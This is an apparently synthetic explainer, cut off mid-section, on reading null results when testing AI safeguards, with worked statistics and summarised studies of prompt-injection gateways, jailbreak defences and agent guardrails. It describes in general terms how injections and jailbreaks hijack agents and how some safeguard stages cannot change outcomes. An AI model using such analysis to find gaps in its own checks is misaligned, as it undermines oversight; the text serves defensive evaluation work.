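# Reading null results in tests of AI safeguards: redundancy or too little data

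## What a null result is and what can cause it

A null result is a comparison that finds no statistically significant difference, meaning that any difference is no larger than chance would readily produce. An AI safeguard is any mechanism meant to reduce the harm an AI system does, such as a filter on its inputs, a rule in its prompt, a permission check before it acts, an audit, or a sanction. To test a safeguard, researchers run the system many times with it and many times without it, then compare the harm rates, the share of runs in which the harm occurs.

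A null result sometimes means that the safeguard does nothing and can be removed. It can also occur when the safeguard works well but another one provides the same protection, when the study is too small, or when the test could never have registered a difference.

The usual experiment is an ablation, which removes or disables one part of a system to see what changes. Allen Newell named the method in 1975 by analogy with studies in biology, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), his reason was that people do not always know what each part of a system contributes, even when the system was deliberately engineered. Ablation is still the normal way to judge layered safeguards. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined 19 layered defences against prompt injection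 (text planted in a document or web page to hijack an AI agent) and found that 16 measure a part's contribution by removing or isolating it.

### An invented example

Suppose an AI agent has two safeguards, A and B, and a team runs it 200 times in each of four conditions.

| Safeguards active | Harmful runs out of 200 | Harm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 40 | 20% |
| A alone | 4 | 2% |
| B alone | 4 | 2% |
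| A and B | 2 | 1% |

This example is invented. To keep the arithmetic simple, the observed counts match the true harm rates exactly, which real counts seldom do. The number of runs is realistic, though. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a safety test of agents that use tools, had about 252 runs per model in each condition.

A on its own cuts harmful runs from 40 to 4, but the team would have missed this if it had run only the ablation, which compares the full system with the same system without A. Removing A raises harmful runs from 2 to 4 in 200. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.69, which is far from significant. The team would report that removing A had no significant effect, and a later reader could take that to mean A is useless.

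### The terms, with numbers

The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, usually that the true effect is zero. For the ablation of A, the null hypothesis is that the agent's true harm rate is the same with and without A.

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the test, were true. The ablation produced six harmful runs, two with A in place and four without. If A made no difference, each harmful run would be about equally likely to fall in either condition. An even split of three and three would then occur about 31% of the time. Every other split is at least as lopsided as two and four, so the p-value is the remaining 69%. By convention, a result is significant when p is below 0.05, and with only six harmful runs, only a split of six to zero would meet that threshold.

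An effect size is how big a difference is, measured here in percentage points of harm rate. Removing A raises the harm rate by 1 point when B is on (from 1% to 2%) and by 18 points when B is off (from 2% to 20%). Even the 1-point increase doubles the harm rate, and over a million runs it would mean 10,000 more harmful ones.

A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that a test at the 5% level would not reject. If the assumptions hold, 95% of intervals computed this way will contain the true effect. For removing A, the interval runs from about −2 to +4 points (by Newcombe's method, which works better for rare events than the textbook formula). The data are therefore consistent with a slight fall in harm, no change, or a rise from 1% to about 5%.

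Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a true difference of a stated size exists. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give a simple case: 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study that asks 100 people will detect the preference more than 80% of the time, and a study that asks 25 people will detect it about 30% of the time. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. In the ablation of A the true effect is 1 point, and 200 runs per condition give a power of about 4%. The team had almost no chance of finding the effect. (One can compute this only because the example stipulates the true rates. With a real agent nobody knows them, and the calculation has to start from an effect that would matter.)

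### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Finding that A's removal made no significant difference in 400 runs does not show that A has no effect. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to this inference in medicine, where people called non-significant trials "negative". The title has since become a stock phrase in statistics.

One of their cases is much like the ablation of A. A trial compared two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. A calculation had shown that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled only 100, which gave it a 5% chance of a significant result if the worthwhile difference existed. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though their confidence interval allowed for cure rates up to 20 percentage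 points apart.

In the other case, researchers combined 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack and found that mortality was 22% lower with the drugs, a highly significant result. Only five of the trials were significant on their own, so simply counting them would have led someone to reject a treatment that saves lives. Altman and Bland say that the string of non-significant trials long delayed recognition of the value of one of the drugs, streptokinase.

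A p-value as high as 0.69 is not positive support for "no effect", although it can feel more like it than 0.06 would. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) use 0.70 to illustrate this mistake in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. Zero effect is compatible with such data, but the most compatible value is always the observed difference, which for A is a 1-point rise in harm. Many other values fit nearly as well. Halsey (2025) also points out, in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, that a p-value cannot show how likely the null hypothesis is, because its calculation assumes that the hypothesis is true.

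Treating non-significance as proof of no effect would also reward bad studies. In *Replication of null results*, Pawel, Heyard and colleagues note that a study with 80% power misses a real effect of the assumed size one time in five, and that studies with less power miss it more often. They were criticising projects that counted a replication of a null result as successful if it was also non-significant. By that standard, a researcher can nearly always succeed by making the sample small enough. Similarly, a developer who wants to drop an expensive safeguard could test it on only 20 runs, and it would very probably look dispensable.

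People with training often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Halsey estimates that around half of research papers report non-significant results this way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals read statistics. In work with Australian university students, 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw it as a confidence interval. That is a good reason to publish the interval, although 13% is still a large share.

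Statisticians disagree about how to remedy this fallacy. Amrhein and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2019 for retiring the concept of statistical significance, partly because of the fallacy. *Statistical significance and its critics* defends significance tests and argues for explaining the fallacy instead. Both sides accept that non-significance does not prove the null hypothesis. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a software package for small-sample AI evaluations, offers a compromise by putting effect sizes and confidence intervals first and keeping p-values for those who expect them.

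A developer who misreads a null result about a safeguard takes away protection that was already there, whereas a doctor who makes the same mistake about a new drug leaves patients with the old treatment. Altman and Bland made a similar distinction. They thought it was usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but doubted that absence of evidence could justify inaction where public health is at stake.

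### Five explanations of a null

If removing a safeguard produces no significant change in harm, at least five things could explain it. Each would leave a different pattern in the results, provided the test collected the right data.

1. The safeguard does nothing. Harm stays the same with or without it in every combination, including when it is the only safeguard, and in a large study the confidence interval stays close to zero.
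2. Another safeguard does the same work. Removing the safeguard changes little while the other one is active and a great deal when the other one is off.
3. There are too few data. The confidence interval includes zero and also includes differences large enough to matter.
4. The test could not show an effect. Harm does not move even when researchers make a change that ought to move it, such as switching every safeguard off.
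5. Opposite effects cancel. Harm rises in some models or tasks and falls in others, and the average barely changes.

The cause of a real null result is often hard to identify. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested individual safeguards against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse. With no defence, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time, with a 95% interval of 69% to 79%. A guard model, a separate model that screens prompts, reduced this to 3%. With five of the six other safeguards, the success rate stayed inside the undefended interval. Redundancy cannot explain these five results, because each safeguard was tested alone. The five may do nothing against this attacker, or each may lower the success rate by a few percentage points, which is too small an effect to establish with 300 attempts per safeguard.

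*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026), a study of agents that edit their own instructions, gives an example of redundancy. It found that deleting a safeguard behind another working one adds almost no observable harm.

Too little data is easier to spot when researchers calculate how large an effect they could have detected. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of agents whose tools fail silently, includes six control comparisons, all null. Their minimum detectable effects, the smallest true differences they had an 80% chance of detecting, were 17 to 23 percentage points, and the paper warns that the nulls "cannot be interpreted as equivalence". One of the six also shows how opposite changes can cancel in a pooled result. Completed tasks rose from 38 to 40 out of 57 with one model and fell from 36 to 34 out of 57 with the other, so the pooled difference was zero. Changes of two tasks in 57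 are well within noise, so this example illustrates only the arithmetic and is not evidence that the treatment helps one model and hurts the other.

A test that cannot show an effect is harder to catch because, as *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) puts it, "failure of the measurement and absence of the effect produce the same number". This study of affective audio modelling, which includes physiological recordings, checked its measurements against known effects, and the checks passed. It then calculated the power available from 30 trials per person and found that its analysis of individuals could not have detected any plausible effect. In a test of AI safeguards, the cause may be attacks too weak to succeed even against an undefended system, or a safeguard whose verdicts barely affect the system's output.

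More than one of the five causes can apply at once, and two do in the example of A and B. A is redundant, since its effect is 18 points with B off and 1 point with B on. The ablation is also badly underpowered to detect that 1-point effect. With a few thousand runs per condition, the rise from 1% to 2% would probably reach significance, but A would still be largely redundant as long as B works.

The ablation alone cannot reveal any of this. In a different agent, A might have no effect and B might provide all the protection, with a true harm rate of 1.5% whether or not A is present. Counts of 2 and 4 in 200 would be ordinary for that agent too. The condition with A alone distinguishes the two agents, because the first has a harm rate of 2% there and the second would have a rate of 20%.

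When ruling out explanations for a null result, it makes sense to check first whether the test could have shown an effect, because if it could not, the other numbers mean little. The second step is to read the results model by model and task by task, which needs no extra runs and may expose effects that cancel out. The third is to work out how large an effect the study could have detected, and the fourth is to bound the effect using the confidence interval and, if the claim is that the effect is negligible, an equivalence test. Testing A and B in combination comes after these steps because it usually needs new runs. The decision whether to keep a safeguard that turns out to be redundant comes last. The same order works for published experiments on governance mechanisms such as audits and sanctions, where readers easily take a non-significant finding as proof that the mechanism fails.

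## Checking that the test could have shown an effect

Medical researchers use the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from a weaker or useless one. EFSPI (2024), a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, takes the definition from ICH E10, the international guideline on choosing control groups. A US Food and Drug Administration notice (GovInfo, 1999) describes the issue as particularly important in trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent, because finding no difference doesn't prove that the trial could have detected one.

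Likewise, removing an AI safeguard can raise the measured harm only if the safeguard is present in one arm of the experiment (one of the conditions compared) and missing from the other. Harmful cases must also reach the safeguard, its verdict must affect what the system does, and the measure of harm must have room to rise. If any of these conditions fails, the result will be null however effective the safeguard is. The last check is whether effects cancel out across models or tasks.

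### Was the safeguard on in one arm and off in the other?

If the switch that should disable a safeguard does nothing, both arms of the test run the same system and any difference between them is noise. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, nearly ran such a comparison. The study simulates workers and robots whose bodies wear out, and gives some of them a pain-like signal and a memory of it so that they can spare a worn part. An appendix lists the mistakes that made this protection look worthless or harmful. In one case, a switch for removing the memory had passed its own test but was missing from the table that carries settings into the training environment, so the "on" and "off" arms would have been identical.

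A common test for such switches is to leave them all at their defaults and confirm that the system behaves as before. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş did this for their prompt-injection study and reproduced the recorded result on all 25,000 prompts. Passing this test shows that adding the switches broke nothing, but a switch that isn't connected to anything would also pass. Maass found the fault only by building the environment the way a real run does. For an AI agent, the simplest equivalent is to count in the logs how often the safeguard ran in each arm.

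Sometimes a safeguard is only partly in place. *FIRE* (2026) evaluates guardrails for software experiments connected to live systems, and describes a rollout that added three guardrails one at a time. The 8% of experiments that ran during the rollout had partial coverage, so the analysis excludes them from both the "before" and "after" groups, which each contain 46% of the experiments.

Other safeguards cannot be switched off. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) plans a separate ablation for most of its safety layers but leaves out scope enforcement, because the storage layer enforces it and no feature flag can disable it. If someone flipped a flag anyway and saw no change, the result would not show that scope enforcement is redundant, because it would still have been running.

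### Did it ever have a case to act on?

A permission check does nothing in a run where the agent never tries anything forbidden. If only 4 of 200 runs contain such an attempt, even a perfect check can prevent at most four harmful runs. The difference between four harmful runs without the check and none with it is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12, Fisher's exact test).

Counting attempts as well as completed harm shows whether a safeguard had anything to stop. In one set of stress tests in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the model Llama 3.1 had an attempt rate of 82% and a completed-violation rate of 41%, so outside enforcement stopped about half of what the model tried. If the attempt rate had been zero, removing that enforcement would have changed nothing. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* addresses this problem by planning to test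 each layer only on scenarios relevant to it. For example, an ablation of permission filtering uses only scenarios that call for permission filtering. The plan is sensible, but the single-layer runs are still future work.

Maass recommends that, before counting an experiment's result, researchers write one line stating how often the rule fired and how often its trigger occurred. This check would have caught four false negatives in the simulations. In one of them, the rule requiring a minimum output was off, so a robot could protect itself by always working gently, with no penalty for low output. Robots with the pain signal produced 11.7 fewer units than these cautious robots. Once Maass restored the minimum-output rule, the signal added 10.2 months of service.

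The number of times a safeguard fired has to be read alongside the number of triggers in the test. A safeguard that never fired is untested if there were no triggers, but if there were 50, it is broken or can't detect those cases.

### Could its verdict change the output?

A safeguard can be on, receive thousands of attacks and classify them correctly, yet have almost no influence because another part of the system determines the outcome. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found this in BARBICAN, a gateway their research group built to screen an AI agent's tool calls for prompt injection.

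BARBICAN has four tiers. The first matches text against known attack patterns, and the second scores how closely its meaning resembles known categories of attack. The third sets two thresholds on that score. Anything that scores between them goes to the fourth tier, the arbitrator, a small neural classifier that labels it "malicious" or "benign". The gateway is fail-closed, meaning it blocks anything still unresolved at the end. The test used 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, and 7,453 of the prompts reached the arbitrator.

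The researchers then changed the arbitrator in four ways, all of which people report as "ablation". Deletion switches the stage off. Substitution leaves it running but overwrites its verdict with a constant. Repair fixes a fault, here a wrong setting that garbled the text before the classifier read it. Transplant swaps in a different classifier, here a stronger one called Prompt Guard 2.

| Change to the arbitrator | Decisions changed out of 25,000 |
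| --- | --- |
| Deleted, with its inputs treated as allowed | 674 |
| Deleted, with its inputs left unresolved | 135 |
| Deleted, with the gateway's own fallback | 12 |
| Verdict fixed to "malicious" | 12 |
| Verdict fixed to "benign" | 140 |
| Repaired | 55 |
| Replaced with Prompt Guard 2 | 16 |

The effect of deleting the arbitrator depends on how the gateway then handles the 7,453 inputs the arbitrator would have judged. If the gateway treats them as allowed, a later check still blocks 6,767 and 686 get through. The intact gateway also released 12 of those, so 674 decisions change. If the inputs stay unresolved, the fail-closed rule blocks nearly all of them, and 135 decisions change. The gateway's fallback for a missing arbitrator treats them all as malicious, which changes 12 decisions.

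Most of the 674 comes from moving inputs out of the "unresolved" category, where the fail-closed rule would have blocked them. So the experiment in effect removed both the arbitrator and the fail-closed rule, but an ordinary ablation table would have listed the whole figure as the arbitrator's effect.

Substitution avoids this because it changes only the arbitrator's answer and leaves the routing and the fail-closed rule in place. A "malicious" verdict always leads to a block. A "benign" verdict leads to a release only if a further rule agrees. Otherwise the input stays unresolved and the gateway blocks it. So the verdict matters only for inputs that the release rule would let go. There were 152 of these, and the intact gateway released 12 and blocked 140. Fixing the verdict to "benign" releases all 152 and so changes 140 decisions, while fixing it to "malicious" blocks them all and changes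 12.

Two limits follow, and neither depends on how good the classifier is:

- No change to the verdicts can alter more than |A| decisions, which is 152 here.
- Compared with always answering "malicious", no classifier can gain more correct decisions than there are benign inputs in A. Here there are none, since all 152 were attacks.

The best possible arbitrator in this position is therefore one that always outputs "malicious", and this did beat the real classifier by 12 decisions. This is because earlier tiers of the cascade had already done most of the sorting. Of the inputs that reached the arbitrator, 96.8% were malicious, and the release rule admitted none of the roughly 237 benign ones.

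The repair and the transplant confirm the limits. The repair raised the classifier's AUC from 0.39 to 0.86. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random attack above a random benign prompt, so random guessing scores 0.5. But the gateway got slightly worse, catching 80.3% of attacks instead of 80.7%. The repaired classifier answered "benign" about twice as often, and because only attacks could be released, every extra release was a mistake.

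Prompt Guard 2 was far better at the arbitrator's job than the faulty classifier it replaced in the transplant, yet the replacement changed only 16 decisions (p = 0.077). This null result does not show that the two classifiers are equally good. Prompt Guard 2 recognised 202 benign inputs as benign, but the gateway blocked all 202. When it was placed in the second tier instead, where its scores decide what goes to the arbitrator, it changed 1,015 decisions, caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms.

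This result may not hold beyond BARBICAN, because Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş chose which experiments to run on their own system, and their in-house generator wrote about four fifths of the prompts. They also simulated a cascade of public classifiers in which about half the inputs reaching the arbitrator were attacks and 1,231 benign inputs were releasable. In that simulation, the arbitrator beat the better of the two constants by 519 decisions, and deletion and substitution gave figures of similar size. So deletion can be informative, but it misleads when nearly all the inputs reaching a stage are attacks or when few benign inputs can be released.

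SafeHarness, a defence that other researchers built, has a more extreme version of the same structure. It consults a language model only after a pattern match, and it flags the input if either the match or the model objects. Since the match has already happened, the model's answer cannot change the flag. (The model also rewrites the text that goes to the agent, so it may still help in a way that the flag does not record.)

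Few published ablations are reported in enough detail for readers to find such a problem. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed 19 layered defences, which were usually tested by removing or isolating parts. Only one came with an explanation of what happens to a stage's inputs when the stage is deleted, and none was tested by fixing a verdict to a constant.

The constant test needs only two runs, one with the verdict fixed to "allow" and one with it fixed to "block". It also finds faults that other tests miss. In the simulated cascade, the researchers deliberately broke the release rule at 42 settings so that no benign verdict could release anything. A check based on constant verdicts caught the fault at all 42 settings. Comparing the system's overall accuracy with that of a known good version caught it at 20, and monitoring the classifier's accuracy never caught it, because the classifier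 was working correctly.

### Could the harm rate still move?

A floor or ceiling effect occurs when an outcome is so near its lowest or highest possible value in every condition that no difference can appear.

A low harm rate affects tests of adding a safeguard differently from tests of removing one. If a system's harm rate is already 1%, a new safeguard can lower it by at most one point, so even an excellent one will look useless. Removing an existing safeguard can still raise the rate. A low rate is a problem for a removal test when the attacks are too weak to harm even an undefended system. Running the attacks with every safeguard off shows whether they are. In the invented example of safeguards A and B, that run gives a harm rate of 20%, so the attacks were strong enough.

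A ceiling effect can even make a study pass an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, had teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents review a software specification with three planted errors. Teams had a visible leader, a hidden coordinator or no leader, each with or without a long set of ethical rules added to the prompt, which made six conditions with 20 to 25 runs each. The outcome was whether a team found at least one error. Every team in all six conditions did, and the equivalence test passed with a margin of 15 percentage points and p below 0.001.

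The calculation is fine, but a team could fail only by missing all three errors, and the agents nearly always found each one. One of the errors was a textbook security hole. The result shows that neither the leadership structure nor the ethical rules made this model miss all three of these easy errors, but it gives little evidence about harder ones.

Another problem is that the scoring relied on keyword matches, which also occurred when there were no planted errors. Fukui gave 60 teams a clean specification, and all 60 produced at least one match. The average number of matches was about 25 for clean documents and 46 for faulty ones, so a score based on the count could have varied more. The counts did not differ significantly between the conditions either, but the p-value for leadership structure was 0.069, which leaves the question open.

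Fukui describes the unchanged performance as a central finding, because in a separate discussion task the hidden coordinator had clearly changed the agents' behaviour. Fukui also lists the ceiling as a limitation and asks for a harder task or a weaker model. A weaker model looks promising, since in small pilots Llama 3.3 70B found at least one error in 11% to 89% of runs.

A time limit can also act as a ceiling. One of Maass's simulations tests whether the pain signal makes a care robot work longer before it loses its certification. The simulation stopped at a fixed time, when 91% of the robots with the signal were still in service, compared with 4% of those without it. It therefore could not record how much longer the protected robots would have lasted. The time limit understated the effect roughly tenfold and gave p = 0.67. When Maass lifted it, p fell below 10<sup>-30</sup>. A safeguard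 test that ends every agent run after 20 steps could understate the safeguard's effect in the same way if most of the harm comes later.

In another of these simulations, the outcome did not vary, which is the easiest symptom to spot. All 120 simulated workers reached exactly age 65.00 under every fixed plan of work, because even the heaviest work did too little damage to end a career before retirement. After Maass recalibrated the damage, 41% of careers ended early.

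Checks like these can also bias a study. Maass notes that every correction in the appendix made the effect larger, and that motivated debugging, in which people look hard for faults in results they dislike and accept the ones they hoped for, would produce the same pattern. To guard against this, Maass chose the severity of the simulated wear by a rule fixed before the corrections. The rule compared three settings with the disability records of 325,549 Swedish construction workers, and only the middle setting came reasonably close. For a safeguard test, the simplest precaution is to write down the checks before the runs and apply them to significant results as well as null ones.

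### Do subgroups move in opposite directions?

In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents running a simulated nuclear power plant. Five agents, all using the same model, act as the control-room crew while an attacker sends them deceptive messages. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, which the simulator determines without an AI judge. They ran each model with and without ten layers of guardrails, with and without an AI safety advisor in the crew, and both in steady operation and during an accident. Each combination had about 72 attack sessions.

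| Setting | GPT-5.4-mini, without → with guardrails | Claude Haiku 4.5, without → with guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady, with advisor | 18.1% → 1.4% | 33.3% → 43.1% |
| Steady, no advisor | 26.4% → 20.8% | 38.2% → 33.3% |
| Accident, with advisor | 40.3% → 29.2% | 33.3% → 33.3% |
| Accident, no advisor | 23.6% → 29.2% | 40.8% → 44.4% |

In steady operation with an advisor, the guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 percentage points on GPT-5.4-mini and raised it by 9.8 points on Claude Haiku 4.5. When the two models are pooled, successful attacks fall from 37 of 144 to 32 of 144, a drop of 3.5 points, with p of about 0.58 by Fisher's exact test. Someone who saw only the pooled figures would report that the guardrails had no significant effect, and would miss a large benefit on one model and a possible harm on the other.

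The harm is less certain than the benefit. Taken separately, the fall in successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini, from 13 to 1, is significant (p about 0.001), but the rise on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 24 to 31, is not (p about 0.3). The data do support a difference between the two models' responses, since their effects are 26.5 points apart and a rough test of that gap gives p of about 0.005. These calculations treat the sessions as independent, but the sessions consist of 36 groups of attacks run twice each, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger. The table's other rows show mixed results for both models, and Lee and colleagues warn that the sharpest reversal comes from one setting and one random seed.

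They suggest a mechanism, which again concerns whether the safeguard had a case to act on. The guardrails respond to structured output such as action requests and citations of procedure. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have put more of its harmful decisions into ordinary prose, which the guardrails did not catch. As the advisor, Claude Haiku 4.5 also approved many fake requests from authority that GPT-5.4-mini vetoed.

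Models can have almost equal overall failure rates and still fail on different attacks. Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attacks against four models, and each model failed on between 8.7% and 12.1% of them. The models mostly failed on different attacks. A third of the attacks succeeded against at least one model, and none succeeded against all four.

When results are split across enough models and tasks, some effects will point in opposite directions by chance. It helps to choose the subgroups before looking at the data, and then to test whether their effects differ. A significant effect in one subgroup and a nonsignificant effect in another do not establish that the two effects differ.

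### A checklist

| Check | What to record | What one can say if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The safeguard was on in one arm and off in the other | How often it ran in each arm | The experiment did not compare the system with and without the safeguard. The result has to be thrown out. |
| It had cases to act on | How often its trigger occurred and how often it fired | With no triggers, the safeguard is untested. With triggers but no firing, it missed the cases it exists for. |
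| Its verdict could change the output | Outcomes with the verdict fixed to "allow" and to "block" | The safeguard has no influence in its current position, and a better one in the same place would have none either. Its accuracy remains an open question. |
| The outcome could move | The harm rate with every safeguard off, and the share of runs that hit a limit | The safeguard made no visible difference on a task this easy, this hard or this short. A different task could show one. |
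| Subgroups moved in the same direction | The effect for each model and task, and a test of whether the effects differ | The average does not describe the individual models. Report each effect separately. |

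## Working out how large an effect the study could have detected

A safeguard test can pass every check on that list and still have too few runs to detect the effect. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study would detect with a given probability, usually 80% (its power). If a study could only have detected a rise in harm of 5 percentage points or more, its null result is very little evidence against a rise of 1 point.

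### The formula for two harm rates

Suppose the true harm rate is p₁ with the safeguard and p₂ without it, and the team runs the system n times in each arm. Chance makes the observed rates differ from the true ones. If the runs are independent, the observed difference scatters around the true difference, d = p₂ − p₁, with a standard deviation of

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

Statisticians call this the standard error. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, a difference is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the observed difference has to land beyond that line 80% of the time. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. The centre here is the true difference, so it has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting d equal to 2.80 × SE and solving for n gives

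n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 (before rounding).

In the invented example, removing safeguard A while B stays on raises the harm rate from 1% to 2%. The bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and d² is 0.0001, so the team needed 2,316 runs per arm but had 200.

The same equation gives the minimum detectable effect if n is known and we solve for d. Since p₂ depends on d, the quickest way is to try values. With 200 runs per arm and a base rate of 1%, setting d to 5 points makes p₂ 6% and 2.80 standard errors equal to 5.1 points, so d must be slightly larger. The two sides are equal at 5.15 points. The smallest rise the study could detect is therefore from 1% to about 6.2%, five times the actual rise.

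The formula uses a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when few harmful runs occur. It gives the 200-run study 13% power to detect the true 1-point effect, whereas an exact calculation for Fisher's test gives the 4% quoted earlier. For Fisher's test, the minimum detectable effect is closer to 5.5 points, and detecting a difference between 1% and 2% takes about 2,500 runs per arm. The formula is good enough for planning, but a team that expects few harmful runs should do the exact calculation.

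Before seeing the data, the team should set d to the smallest rise in harm that would change the decision about the safeguard. This is a judgment, and no formula gives the value. 200 runs are nearly enough if only a rise of 5 or 6 percentage points would matter, but far too few if a rise of 1 point (10,000 extra harmful runs in a million) would. The 80% power is also a convention, and raising it to 90% increases the required number of runs from 2,316 to 3,100.

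### Why rare harms need so many runs

| True harm rates compared | Runs needed per arm | Harmful runs expected in both arms together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% and 20% | 44 | 10 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 | 59 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 | 69 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 | 71 |

The last three rows each compare a harm rate with its double. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the formula for a doubling simplifies to roughly 23.5/p, so a harm that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many runs. This is because runs without harm contribute very little, and the study needs about 70 harmful runs (last column) to establish a doubling, however many runs that takes in total.

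The first row is the effect of removing A when B is already off. Detecting it takes only 44 runs per arm (about 55 for Fisher's test), so the experiment that would have shown what A can do also needed far fewer runs. Showing that A's effect depends on B is a different comparison and requires its own sample size.

Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight widely used test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate, the improvement safety reports most commonly claim. If the harm rate starts at 1%, power ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, which has 2,100. Power is 18.7% for HarmBench (400 prompts) and 22.6% for AdvBench (520 prompts), two well-known sets of adversarial prompts. To reach 80% power, a study would need about 3,679 prompts per arm in a one-sided test, which looks for a change in one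 direction only, or 4,670 in a two-sided test. Both figures follow from the formula above, with 6.18 in place of 7.85 for the one-sided test.

Kaur assumed the 1% rate and did not measure it on any model, so these percentages reflect only the number of prompts in each suite, not its quality. XSTest, for instance, measures whether models refuse harmless requests. The results also depend heavily on the assumed rate, and at 8%, half of the suites have enough power. A suite that is too small to compare two models may still be large enough to put a useful upper bound on one model's harm rate.

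A team that cannot do thousands of runs can instead make the harm more common. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the attack, the scoring rule and the sampling method as well as the model. If stronger attacks raise the two rates from 1% and 2% to 10% and 20%, the study needs 197 runs per arm instead of 2,316. The result applies to those stronger attacks, and the team would have to argue that it carries over to weaker ones.

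The attack also has to succeed more often in one condition than in the other. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one. One failed campaign is then as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses to a fixed set of prompts that elicit harm once in 1,000 tries from the unsafe model and once in 2,000 from the safe one. A campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against both models provides no evidence, which is the ceiling effect again.

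### What counts as one observation

The formula assumes n independent runs. Ten runs of one task are usually not independent, because an agent that is easy to attack on a task in one run tends to be easy to attack on it in the others. Statisticians call the runs of one task a cluster and measure their similarity by the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks and 1 when every run of a task has the same outcome.

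With m runs in each cluster, the usual correction divides the number of runs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the 200 runs in each arm of the invented example were ten runs of each of 20 tasks, with different tasks in the two arms and ρ = 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The 200 runs would then give about as much information as 105 independent runs, and the minimum detectable effect would rise from 5.2 points to 8.4. The loss is larger in Kaur's example, where 25 prompts per cluster and the same ρ reduce the effective sample size to 29% of the nominal one.

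Each repeat of the same task adds less information than the last. At ρ = 0.1, repeating a task never gives more information than ten independent runs would, but adding new tasks has no such limit.

Observations are easy to miscount. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that for 4 of 328 prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. But the researchers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The card gives the share of prompts that produced a harmful response, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but readers can't use it to work out the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. Attempts by human attackers are also easy to miscount. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, has made one attempt, and a second independent attempt means starting again with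 a different person or with no memory of the first.

Runs can also share a model, a random seed or a prompt template. Which of these matters depends on the claim. A thousand runs on two models may say a lot about those two, but for a claim about language models in general the sample is two. (Some governance studies have very few units in just this sense.)

### Running the same cases in both arms

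The design effect above applies when each arm has its own tasks. If both arms run the same tasks, a task's difficulty affects them equally and drops out of the difference. This is called pairing, and it can recover much of the lost precision.

Each pair consists of one run with the safeguard and one without it, on the same case. Score the pair +1 if only the run without the safeguard is harmful, −1 if only the run with it is harmful, and 0 if the outcomes agree. The average score is d, the effect. If s is the share of pairs whose outcomes differ, the variance of a score is s − d², and the number of pairs needed for 80% power is

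n = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d²

For safeguard A, pairing helps most if every attack that succeeds with A in place also succeeds without it. Then only 1% of pairs differ, all in the same direction, and the study needs about 780 pairs instead of 2,316 runs per arm. In the worst plausible case, the two outcomes in a pair are unrelated. Then 2.96% of pairs differ and the study needs 2,316 pairs, so pairing gains nothing. Where a real agent falls between these cases depends on how often its result changes when it repeats the same case.

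Even with pairing, a team that wants to draw a conclusion about tasks in general still has to use the number of tasks as its sample size, not the number of repeated runs, because a safeguard may help more on some tasks than on others.

### Noise between reruns

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, measured how much an agent's results change when nothing relevant to the claim changes. They mainly used Agent Security Bench, which has 400 cases in the setting they chose. Each case gives an agent a task, some ordinary tools, and a malicious tool whose description contains an injected instruction. They varied the hash seed, which affects how Python orders certain collections. In this benchmark, the seed happens to determine where the malicious tool appears in the agent's list of tools.

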